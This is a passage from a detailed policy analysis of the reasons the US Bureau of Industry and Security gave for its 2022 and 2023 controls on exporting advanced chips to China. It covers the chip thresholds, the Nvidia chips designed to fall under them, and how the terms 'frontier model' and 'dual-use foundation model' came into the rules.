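# The stated reasons for US chip export controls in the October 2023 and December 2024 rules

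## US chip export controls and the reasons given in October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful computer chips and of the machines that make advanced chips. The government said China was using such chips to modernize its armed forces, design weapons and watch its citizens. It tightened the restrictions in October 2023 and again in December 2024. By then its explanations used two new terms. "Frontier models" are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and "dual-use foundation models" are large general-purpose models with civilian uses that could also seriously endanger security. Whether the reasons also changed depends largely on what the government had already said in 2022.

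### Licences, interim rules and preambles

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, issued the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) defines dual-use goods as those with both civilian and military applications. The State Department handles most controls on munitions, and the Treasury handles restrictions that follow from economic sanctions.

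Export controls set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually require a licence for exports rather than banning them. BIS publishes a list of products, the Commerce Control List, in which each entry gives a technical description and the destinations covered. An exporter whose product fits the description, and whose customer is in one of those places, must apply for a licence before shipping. BIS then reviews the application under a published policy. A presumption of denial means the exporter should expect a refusal, while in case-by-case review BIS considers factors such as the customer and the level of technology. The October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set a presumption of denial for most applications. The main exception covered chipmaking equipment for plants in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain partner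 countries. BIS expected about 1,700 extra applications a year, about 1,600 of them for chips and the computers that contain them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 2022 rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has answered public comments. US agencies normally have to propose a rule and hear objections first, but Congress exempted BIS from that step. The equipment controls took effect on the day of release and the chip controls two weeks later, while the public at first had until 12 December to comment. Some commenters objected to the speed. BIS replied in its October 2023 rule on chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

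In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) described the 2022 rule as the start of a series of interim final rules. BIS answered critics of the 2022 rule in the opening pages of the later rules, so some of the best evidence about its reasons in 2022 dates from 2023.

Those opening pages are the preamble, the part of a published rule that comes before the binding text and explains it. Federal regulations require every agency to write a preamble that tells a non-expert reader the basis and purpose of the rule (eCFR, *Preamble requirements*). An agency also uses the preamble of a final rule to discuss the comments it received, according to the federal mine-safety regulator (MSHA, *What is a preamble?*).

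A rule's preamble is about the best source for the reasons a government gave. It is deliberate and public, a senior official signs it (in this case, an assistant secretary of commerce), and critics can quote it back at the agency for years. It is much weaker evidence of why officials acted. Congress lets BIS use its powers only for certain purposes, so BIS will describe its actions in terms of those purposes whether or not they were its motives. When one commenter objected that the 2022 rule ran against America's own advocacy of free trade, BIS answered that it had imposed the controls to protect national security and not as "protective trade measures". That may well be true, but BIS would have had every reason to write the same sentence if it were false.

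The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets out the purposes of export controls in its statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811). After full consideration of the effect on the economy, controls may be placed on goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, and on goods whose restriction would significantly further US foreign policy. Controls may serve to keep goods from contributing to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, to terrorism, or to threatening military programmes; to preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States; and to carry out its foreign policy, in which Congress expressly included the protection of human rights. The section also covers US technological leadership, but mainly as a limit on controls, since the executive must keep checking that they do not damage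 it. BIS may use its authority only to further these objectives. The section does not mention artificial intelligence, so a reason for controls that concerns AI must be tied to one of the listed purposes, such as preventing weapons proliferation or protecting human rights.

### What the rule restricted

A chip came under the new control only if it met two thresholds. The first was 4,800 for computing power, which BIS calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers reaches this threshold (600 × 8 = 4,800), as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The second was 600 gigabytes per second for data exchange with other chips, excluding working memory, summed over all inputs and outputs in both directions. A chip whose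 links ran at 599 gigabytes per second therefore stayed outside this control regardless of its computing power, and designers could rework a chip to fall below the threshold.

Both numbers matter for AI. Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal values, called weights, as the model processes an enormous amount of text or images. One chip could not finish that much arithmetic in a useful time, so developers divide the work among thousands of fast chips. These chips must keep exchanging intermediate results, and slow links between them leave expensive processors idle.

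BIS restricted the making of chips as well as their sale. It added to the Control List certain machines that deposit very thin layers of metal on silicon wafers. It also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that the item would help develop or produce chips at a plant in China that makes advanced-node chips. These are chips beyond set manufacturing limits:

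- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or from a process of 16/14 nanometres or less;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

The rules included a separate control on supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. It did this through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology come from factories outside the United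 States, and that an ordinary export control would not have reached them.

### The stated reasons

BIS set out its reasons on the first three pages of the rule in the Federal Register (87 FR 62186–88). It filed the chips under "regional stability", one of its standing categories, but also gave more specific reasons. The government had considered how advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment contribute to military modernization, including the development of weapons of mass destruction, and to human rights abuses. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to make its military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous military systems such as those for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using the technology for calculations for nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced missiles, and was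 using AI surveillance tools to monitor and track its citizens without regard for their basic rights.

BIS had better support for some of these claims than for others. It could cite its own earlier findings for the claim about weapons design. In 2015 it had acted against China's National University of Defense Technology over two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which it believed China was using for work on nuclear explosives. In April 2021 it had listed seven more organisations for supporting Chinese military actors, military modernization or programmes for weapons of mass destruction. On surveillance, the 28 organisations include the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek and the camera maker Dahua, all of which BIS had put on the Entity List in October 2019 over the repression of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. BIS cited no evidence for its claim about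 military decision-making, the one nearest to AI.

The case for restricting chipmaking equipment relies more heavily on concerns about weapons of mass destruction, partly for legal reasons. Part of the package restricted what American citizens and companies could do to help Chinese chip plants, even with goods outside BIS's jurisdiction. Congress had authorised controls on such activity in connection with a short list of dangers, including nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and foreign military intelligence. BIS therefore had to connect advanced chips with something on the list. It argued that faster chips make possible the heavy computation needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles, and it quoted an April 2021 forecast by the US intelligence community that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

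BIS wrote that the ability to produce such chips "indigenously within China" would be contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests. This sentence directly follows a remark about weapons, so it is possible to read too much into it. Still, BIS is objecting here to China's ability to make the chips, while most of its objections in the preamble are to what China does with them.

A commenter wrote that research indicated China's military systems rely mainly on older, less sophisticated chips made in China, on which US controls would have little effect. BIS conceded in 2023 that certain Chinese weapons may not need the most advanced chips. It still argued that advanced chips matter for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help design weapons, but again cited no source. This claim is narrower than the list of uses in the 2022 preamble.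 It rests largely on computers that help design weapons, which need not be inside a weapon and may be in a civilian research centre.

To justify restricting sales to civilian buyers, BIS relied on military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology and research serve its armed forces. The existing controls on Americans' activities generally applied only when a person knew that the work would contribute to a prohibited use. BIS reasoned that if the Chinese government is removing the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, sellers can no longer tell where their goods will end up, and a control that depends on their knowledge becomes less effective. The new chip control is therefore based on the chip's performance and destination country. BIS repeated the argument in 2023 and added that China had been open about the importance of advanced AI to the strategy.

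Anyone who accepts this premise no longer needs proof that a particular buyer has military ties. The preamble contains no estimate of how often civilian chips reach the Chinese armed forces. The premise is particularly relevant to AI, because a seller cannot predict the final use of a general-purpose technology.

### Artificial intelligence in the 2022 text

The preamble to the October 2022 rule discusses AI only in one long paragraph, and the terms "frontier" and "foundation model" appear nowhere in the rule. BIS first mentioned AI applications as one way advanced computing improves the processing and analysis of data. It then noted China's announced intention to become the world leader in AI by 2030 and discussed the surveillance tools. BIS ended the paragraph by saying it aimed to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities" for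 uses contrary to US interests.

The government said in 2022 that it wanted to hold back Chinese AI, but qualified this aim by referring to how the AI might be used. It treated AI, like supercomputing, as a technique that makes commanders, weapons designers and police more effective. BIS did not describe any model as dangerous in itself or distinguish large general-purpose models from narrow systems, such as one that recognises faces or steers a radar jammer.

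The technical notes in the binding text show that their drafters had AI hardware in mind. To measure a chip's computing power, BIS counted the work of what it called primitive computational units, which may contain "modifiable weights", and it gave artificial neurons as an example. Among the products covered, it named neural processors and tensor processing units, which are chips for AI work. The data-transfer threshold also suggests a concern with AI because it picks out chips suited to working in large groups, although a supercomputer that models nuclear explosions needs such chips too.

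### Sullivan's "lead" and BIS's answer

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described the purpose more bluntly three weeks before the rule. He was speaking about technology strategy on 16 September 2022 at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy organisation. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the United States had used a "sliding scale" in export controls, aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He argued that the strategic environment no longer allowed this, and that in technologies as foundational as advanced logic and memory chips, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

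Sullivan grouped AI with microelectronics and quantum information systems as one of three families of technology that he said would matter most over the coming decade. He credited this group with driving military modernization as well as with new scientific discoveries and economic growth. He also concluded from that year's controls on Russia that export controls could be more than preventive, because they could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities.

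Keeping a lead over China in chips is a different aim from those in the preamble, which concern harmful uses. Any Chinese progress in chips narrows the lead, even if the chips go into hospital scanners, whereas a control based on harmful uses should in principle leave harmless ones alone. The two aims can be reconciled if a lead in chips is a means to military superiority, which is one of the purposes Congress listed, but BIS did not make that argument in October 2022. Its closest statement was the sentence about indigenous production.

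BIS addressed Sullivan's remarks a year later, after a commenter quoted them as "as large a lead as possible" (omitting the "of"). The commenter considered the 2022 rule a significant shift of policy and doubted that the United States could keep such a lead by acting alone and alienating its allies. In its reply (88 FR 73462, Topic 10), BIS called Sullivan's remarks an example of the administration previewing its policy and described the 2022 controls as consistent with that policy. BIS did not use the word "lead" anywhere in the reply, and said that the controls "resulted from the speed of the technological advancements" that could serve the most sensitive national security activities and further human rights violations.

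A more sympathetic commenter raised the same point, arguing that the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that put over $52 billion into the American semiconductor industry, would help preserve the large technological gap with China. BIS agreed that the law was important for US leadership, but wrote that the October 2022 rule addressed concerns about China acquiring these capabilities and using them in work on weapons of mass destruction. BIS added that the most effective policy would both restrict key technologies where security required it and promote the technological leadership of the United States and its allies. It thus treated leadership as something to promote alongside the controls, and still justified the controls themselves by what China might do with the chips.

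## The October 2023 chip threshold and the loopholes it closed

Nvidia, the American designer of the leading AI chips, lawfully continued to sell AI chips in China after October 2022. Its A100 and H100 now needed a licence, so it offered Chinese customers two near-copies, the A800 and H800. In August 2023 the company described these as alternatives that did not need a licence, DigiTimes reported. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a new threshold that covered both chips, along with measures against bulk purchases of weaker chips and purchases through subsidiaries or third countries. The gaps that BIS treated as loopholes are evidence of what it had wanted the 2022 rule to prevent.

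### The A800 and H800

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both thresholds, 4,800 for computing power and 600 gigabytes per second for link speed. The A100's links ran at exactly 600. Nvidia kept the same computing power in the A800 but cut the link speed to 400, which put the chip outside the rule. According to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), from the Washington think tank CSIS, the A800 could still perform complex AI tasks and became a top seller in China.

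The H800 had far more computing power. Lenovo Press, which documents Lenovo's servers, lists a peak of 3,026 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the plug-in card versions of both the H100 and the H800. This figure assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS does not count that shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,513 trillion. Multiplying 1,513 by the 8-bit length gives 12,104, about two and a half times the limit.

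Slower links hinder training, but engineers can partly compensate by dividing the work so that the chips exchange less data. BIS said it had studied the first year of the controls, drawing on open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community, and had learned that certain chips outside the rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (88 FR 73473). It published no measurements. The A800's popularity is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, since Chinese buyers could not lawfully get anything better.

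BIS responded by dropping link speed from the test, so any data-centre chip with enough computing power now needed a licence. The H800 was far above the threshold. The A800, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores 4,992, was above it by 4 per cent.

The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to its main products, the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, according to NVIDIA's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had been pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the November deadline.

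### Bulk purchases of smaller chips

If the rule had limited only computing power, buyers could have got around it by using larger numbers of chips that each scored below 4,800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that officials wanted to lower the limit to 1,600 but found that this alone would also cover discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. BIS therefore added a measure of how much computing power a chip has for its size.

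The BIS rule defines the two quantities as follows (88 FR 73503):

- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. AI software consists largely of this step. Manufacturers conventionally count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2 and why data sheet figures already include that doubling. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter must use whichever gives the highest TPP and add up the results for all the processing units on the chip. The measure is nearly the same as the one from 2022, with clearer instructions.

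A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind typical of processes at about 16 nanometres and below. It excludes separate memory stacks, as an assistant secretary of commerce explained at a briefing that CSET cites.

A density limit stops companies from avoiding the controls by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. The H800's processor has a TPP of 12,104 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 12,104 ÷ 814, or about 14.9. A quarter of that processor, sold as a separate chip, would have a TPP of 3,026, which is under a limit of 4,800. Its density would still be about 14.9, because its area would also shrink to a quarter.

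BIS combined the two measures into two tiers. Tier a, for the most powerful chips, covers a chip with either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

Tier b covers a chip with either:

- a TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 to below 5.92.

Nvidia's L4, a slim card that draws 72 watts, is an example of a small data-centre chip. Nvidia advertises 485 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, which means 242.5 trillion without it and a TPP of 1,940. Its processor, the AD104, measures 294.5 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Ada Lovelace and GeForce RTX 40-Series*. The density is therefore about 6.6, which puts the L4 in tier a with the H100. The L4 had fallen below both thresholds in the 2022 rule, with less than half the necessary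 computing power and a connection of only 64 gigabytes per second.

Six L4 cards have a combined TPP of 11,640, close to that of one H800 card. BIS used this kind of sum to justify the density limit, writing that smaller chips in combination would be "equally powerful" as restricted ones. Smaller chips can match the total TPP, but they are less effective for training a large model, because six cards that communicate at 64 gigabytes per second will spend much of their time waiting for one another. BIS had just dropped the only part of the old test that distinguished chips that work well in large groups from those that do not. The new test therefore covers some products that are poorly suited to training, and CSET observed that it went beyond the chips needed to train the most advanced models.

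The density limit also has a floor. A chip with a TPP of 1,599 is unrestricted at any density, so a buyer with enough money and patience could still assemble a large number of them. But the buyer could not mount several on one circuit board and have them counted separately, because BIS applies the limits to the whole board, as it had since 2022.

### Gaming chips and the notification route

Graphics chips for video games perform much the same arithmetic as AI chips, and a TPP limit of 1,600 would have covered many consumer chips. BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. It wanted to keep the controls from covering more consumer products as they became faster.

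Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, exceeded the 4,800 threshold by about 10 per cent. The company then made a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of 4,707, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*. Its die measures 608.4 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 7.7, well inside tier a. The exemption allowed the 4090D to go to China without a licence because it was a gaming product, while the L4, with about two-fifths of its computing power, needed one.

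BIS and exporters' lawyers decide whether a chip counts as a data-centre chip by looking at its features, such as a socket for fast connections, and at how the company advertises it. These suggest what the maker intended, but they do not prevent a buyer from filling a server with gaming cards. BIS evidently saw the line as provisional, since it asked the public how to refine it to exempt more chips that "would not raise concerns for use in training large-scale AI systems".

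BIS also created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, as a middle option between requiring a full licence and imposing no control. It is open to data-centre chips in tier b and to gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090. An exporter with a written purchase order from China notifies BIS before the first shipment. BIS and the other export-control agencies have 25 calendar days to review the notice, after which the exporter learns whether it may use the exception. Sales to military users or for military uses do not qualify.

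In practice, this gives the government a veto. CSET called the arrangement an expedited licence and noted that nobody outside the government knew the standard for approval. BIS explained that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still train large AI systems on the weaker chips of tier b (88 FR 73474). On this reasoning, weaker chips only make training more expensive, so BIS wanted to know who was buying them.

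### Foreign subsidiaries and third countries

The 2022 chip controls applied to exports to China and Macau, so a Chinese company could have a subsidiary elsewhere buy the chips and install them in a data centre there. BIS cited credible open-source reporting that some companies had done this. Others used intermediaries or smugglers. CSIS reported that SenseTime, which was already on the Entity List, had been accused of using intermediaries, and estimated that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. That estimate may well include chips that arrived legally before the controls.

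BIS extended the licence requirement to another 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It chose them from three existing groups: countries that raise national security concerns, countries that raise missile technology concerns, and countries under a US arms embargo. It left out countries that also belong to either of two groups of friendly countries, so the extension did not cover Israel or Cyprus.

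There were signs of diversion in some of the added countries. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) pointed to Kyrgyzstan, where trade in chips had risen anomalously after years of very little. BIS was also particularly concerned about countries with "AI commercial and research ties" to China. CSET found that, among the added countries, Chinese researchers most often wrote AI papers with colleagues in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. According to NVIDIA, the government had already required licences in July 2023 for some A100 and H100 products bound for certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East.

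A wider list of countries does not deal with subsidiaries in places that are not on it, such as Germany. For these BIS required a licence if a party to the sale has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. CSET said that BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters against evasion. Its examples show how the parts fit together:

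- An H100 for a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba in Saudi Arabia needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse.
- An H100 for a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud in Saudi Arabia also needs a licence, which BIS will probably grant.
- An H100 for a subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent in Germany needs a licence, which BIS will decide case by case.

The nationality of the parent company therefore matters more than the country the chips are shipped to. BIS said it feared that Chinese companies would set up servers abroad "to continue to train their AI models" in ways contrary to US security. But the control applies to the sale of chips, and a Chinese company could still rent computing time from a foreign cloud provider. BIS left that gap open and asked for comments on it.

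Chinese companies could also design powerful chips themselves and have a foreign factory make them. The rule already restricted this if the designers had used American software, but a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan cannot easily tell from a design file how the finished chip will score. BIS added a simpler warning sign, requiring manufacturers to investigate further if a chip combines more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory (memory chips stacked vertically and packaged beside a processor to feed it data quickly). In a separate rule, BIS put 13 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, including the AI-chip designers Biren and Moore Threads.

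### The H20

Nvidia had new chips for China ready before the rule was due to take effect. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described three of them, the H20, L20 and L2, in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* on 9 November 2023. They wrote that they had expected the update to close every conceivable loophole, but that Nvidia had placed its designs right at the limits on both performance and density.

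The H20 belongs to the same family as the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists its speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 148 trillion 16-bit operations. Either figure gives a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8 or 148 × 16). TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its density as 2.9, which is 2,368 divided by a die area of 814 square millimetres.

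With these numbers, the H20 meets none of the four conditions. Its TPP is less than half of 4,800. Its TPP is above 1,600, but its density is far below the 5.92 that would also be needed to put it in tier a. Tier b begins at a TPP of 2,400 for low-density chips, and the H20 falls 32 points short. For other chips, tier b begins at a density of 3.2, and the H20 is just under that. Nvidia therefore did not need a licence or the notification route. It had told shareholders that it was working on products that did not require "a license or advance notice".

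| Chip | TPP | Density | Export to China under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 (card) | 12,104 | 14.9 | Licence needed (tier a) |
| L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Licence needed (tier a) |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | Free, as a gaming chip |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free |

Nvidia kept the H20's density low by putting relatively little computing power on a large die. Wccftech reports that only 78 of the design's 144 processing blocks are active, but the rule counts the whole area of the die, including the inactive parts. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs a die of about 750 square millimetres to keep its density under 3.2 (2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750), and the H20's die was large enough.

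The threshold hindered training roughly as BIS intended. The fastest version of the H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match it, each with as much silicon as an H100. Nvidia also appears from its accounts to have lost business. China's share of its data-centre revenue fell from 19 per cent in the year to January 2023 to a mid-single-digit percentage in the last quarter of the year to January 2024.

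The H20 was much better at inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or produce text. To produce each word, chips must read the language model's weights from memory, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. BIS had set no limit on memory speed and no longer limited link speed. Nvidia gave the H20 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and links that run at 900 gigabytes per second, 50 per cent faster than the old link limit. Patel and colleagues calculated that one of the new chips would run large language models over 20 per cent faster than the banned H100, and Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* later gave the same figure for the H20. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H20 was the best AI chip that American companies were allowed to sell to China before President Trump approved sales of the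 H200.

### AI training as the test

BIS called the A800 and H800 a problem because they could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had restricted. It did not claim that they were nearly as good for simulating missiles or nuclear explosions, although those uses had been central to its case in 2022. It began its explanation of the new limits with the aim of ensuring that chips "for AI training are controlled" (88 FR 73474). The tiers also reflect this focus on AI training. BIS controlled one group of chips more lightly because training a large system on them would cost more, and exempted another because few people would use them for that purpose.

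The formula also favours AI performance over simulation performance. Physical simulations of the kind weapons designers run generally need 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training can use 16 bits or fewer. Lenovo Press lists 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the fastest H100. That figure would give the chip a TPP of 4,288, which would put it in tier b and make it eligible for the notification route. Its 8-bit performance gives it a TPP of 15,832, which puts it in the top tier.

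The October 2023 threshold is weak evidence of a new purpose. The 2022 threshold used almost the same formula, so it had the same bias towards AI from the start, and the separate control on supercomputers, which counts 64- and 32-bit arithmetic, stayed in force. BIS presented the changes as repairs that would make the original controls more effective, and CSIS also concluded that the intention behind the rules had not changed. A chip that is good at training AI is only a loophole if the rule was already meant to restrict AI training. At most, the new threshold shows that BIS now said openly which capability it was measuring.

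BIS wrote that it wanted to cover chips still useful for training "advanced AI with military applications", but the formulas it used to decide which chips to control don't measure military use. The same H800 can train a system that recommends products or one that identifies targets, and BIS relied on its argument about military-civil fusion to treat the two alike. The rest of the preamble makes clear that its stated reason for restricting AI training was still military.

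The H20 fits this reason rather badly. BIS was worried about military uses such as battlefield decision-making and automatic target recognition, and an army that uses AI for these purposes is running finished models. A control on training can prevent these uses only if China cannot get a suitable model another way, such as by downloading one that a foreign company has published. The Institute for Progress urged BIS to cover inference chips, and argued that inference had become central to training and improving models. That argument was harder to make in October 2023, when developers improved their models mainly by training them on more data with more chips.

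## How frontier and dual-use foundation models entered the October 2023 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for the October 2023 chip rule twice. In the summary and introduction, it referred only to "advanced AI models". The second version came fifteen pages later, after BIS's answers to public comments, in a section on national security. It added frontier models and dual-use foundation models, and left out surveillance, which had been one of BIS's main reasons in 2022.

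### The opening pages

The only aim BIS gave in the summary (88 FR 73458) was to further restrict China's ability to obtain critical technologies for modernizing its armed forces. In the introduction, it added high-tech surveillance to its concerns, alongside weapons of mass destruction and advanced weapons systems. BIS wrote that chips and supercomputers contribute to all three, partly through AI and partly through exascale supercomputers, which can perform a billion billion calculations per second.

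BIS then said that advanced AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of everything on that list, and that China wanted the chips to build such models and surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. In 2022 BIS had treated AI as a technique, much like supercomputing, but it now described a model as a product that developers make with chips and armies then use to design or operate weapons. Surveillance was still on the list, so BIS was also claiming here that AI models improve surveillance.

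BIS, citing the Export Control Reform Act, said in the introduction that it had tried not to undercut American leadership. It did not give leadership as a reason for the controls.

One sentence in the introduction is clearly a mistake, because it literally means that advanced chips are critical for "preventing or limiting" the development of weapons of mass destruction. BIS presumably meant that the controls were critical for that purpose. The companion rule on chipmaking equipment has a very similar sentence without the extra words, and its meaning is clear. This error is a reason not to read too much into any single word in the rule, including "frontier".

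### The new terms and the argument for them

BIS opened the section on national security with "As noted earlier in the rule" and called "advanced or frontier AI capabilities, such as large dual-use AI foundation models" particularly problematic (88 FR 73473). But BIS had not said this in those terms earlier in the rule. On the preceding pages, the word "frontier" appears only in the summary of a commenter's view, who expected China to face pressure to stay at the frontier of AI.

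BIS evidently used the new terms as another name for the advanced AI models in its introduction, which makes it less likely that the change was meant to announce a new concern. Someone may also have updated the wording in one part of the rule but not the other. A few lines later, BIS mentions the use of "such items" to develop AI models, though the section hasn't named any items, which slightly supports this explanation. An almost identical sentence in the equipment rule does follow a list of items, so officials may have adapted both sentences from one draft.

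The argument has three steps:

1. Developers train large AI models on advanced chips.
2. The models help China design and use weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and make its military decisions faster and more accurate.
3. These improvements bring China closer to its goal of surpassing the military capability of the United States and its allies.

BIS described these concerns as "paramount" in its decision to issue the rule.

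The first step is uncontroversial. BIS's source for China's goal in the third step was the February 2023 Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence community's yearly public report on threats to the country. The argument depends mostly on the second step, but BIS gave no source or example for it. BIS did quote the same assessment on how rapidly China was expanding its AI and big data analytics, but that is evidence of China's progress in AI, not evidence that AI models were improving anyone's weapons.

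In BIS's defence, it wrote only that the models "can lead to" better weapons, and a regulator can act before such weapons exist. Some of its evidence may also be classified, since it said it had drawn on the intelligence community. Still, readers of the rule have to take the step from models to weapons largely on trust.

In 2022, BIS had already written that advanced computing made Chinese military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. In 2023, it named the same improvements but credited them to large AI models. The claim about weapons design changed more. In 2022, BIS based it on supercomputers, which help designers by calculating how a nuclear explosion or a missile would behave. In 2023, BIS based it on large AI models but did not explain how they would help designers.

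### Frontier models and warfare

On the next page BIS turned to the chips that the 2022 thresholds had missed. It feared that developers could use them to train frontier models with "the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications" (88 FR 73474), and it listed the applications:

- unmanned "intelligent combat systems", such as combat drones;
- better awareness of the battlefield and better decisions on it;
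- multidomain operations, in which forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks act together;
- automatic target recognition;
- autopiloting;
- "missile fusion", which BIS did not explain but which probably means combining data from several sensors to guide a missile;
- precise guidance for hypersonic platforms, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound;
- cyber attacks.

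This list is longer and more concrete than the one from 2022, in which BIS mentioned radar, signals intelligence and jamming as uses of AI. The 2022 text also mentioned hypersonic missiles, but as something China used supercomputers to design. In 2023, BIS was concerned with how a model might steer them.

BIS objected to frontier models because of what the Chinese state could do with them. Every application on the list is military. Cyber attacks are the only item that a private group could easily take up, and BIS counted them as warfare too. BIS did not suggest anywhere in the preamble that a frontier model might escape its developers' control or help terrorists build a weapon, although both were familiar worries by 2023.

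BIS came closest to expressing a more general fear in its reply to a sympathetic commenter (Topic 11), who wrote that unmonitored AI and supercomputers might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the world at large. Its full reply was "BIS agrees." Even this commenter had praised the 2022 rule for addressing the military use of computers.

Frontier models suit some uses on the list better than others. A large general-purpose model is a plausible tool for battlefield decisions, multidomain operations and cyber attacks, which all involve varied information, much of it text or code. But engineers have long built smaller, specialised systems for target recognition, autopiloting and missile guidance, partly because the software has to run on hardware that fits inside the weapon. A frontier model might still help engineers write and test such systems, or serve as the source for a smaller model,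 but BIS made neither argument. If specialised systems are enough, a control designed around the training of very large models will do less to prevent these uses than one would expect from the list.

BIS also left it unclear which models it meant. It wrote of frontier models "that have" the most potential for warfare, and of foundation models "with capabilities of concern". Either phrase could describe all such models or only the dangerous ones. BIS did not say which capabilities were of concern, and it defined neither frontier models nor dual-use foundation models. It used the second term again in its questions to the public about cloud computing and hardware limits, and Executive Order 14110 gave that term a legal definition later in October 2023. The vagueness did not affect exporters, because licence requirements do not depend on which models someone might train with a chip.

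### Where surveillance went

BIS did not mention surveillance in either of the two paragraphs that contain the new terms. It wrote in the introduction that AI models improve weapons and surveillance, but in the national security section it listed only weapons and military decisions. The closest it came to mentioning surveillance there was quoting a sentence from the Annual Threat Assessment, which ends with the warning that China's AI and data analytics "could expand beyond domestic use". The domestic use may well be surveillance, but BIS did not say so, and it was concerned about the expansion.

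The omission is a little odd, because BIS's heading for the section covers foreign policy as well as national security, and Congress had put the protection of human rights under foreign policy. One possible explanation is that facial recognition cameras run on specialised systems, and police don't need a frontier model to track people. Another is that BIS thought it had said enough, since it described the changes as consistent with the concerns in the 2022 rule, which include surveillance.

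BIS still counted surveillance among its reasons for the controls as a whole, and it mentioned human rights in several of its answers to the public. But it explained its concern about frontier models, which was new in 2023, in purely military terms.

### Older chips, Chinese ambition and free trade

The answers to the public matter here because some commenters had questioned the steps of the argument before BIS set it out.

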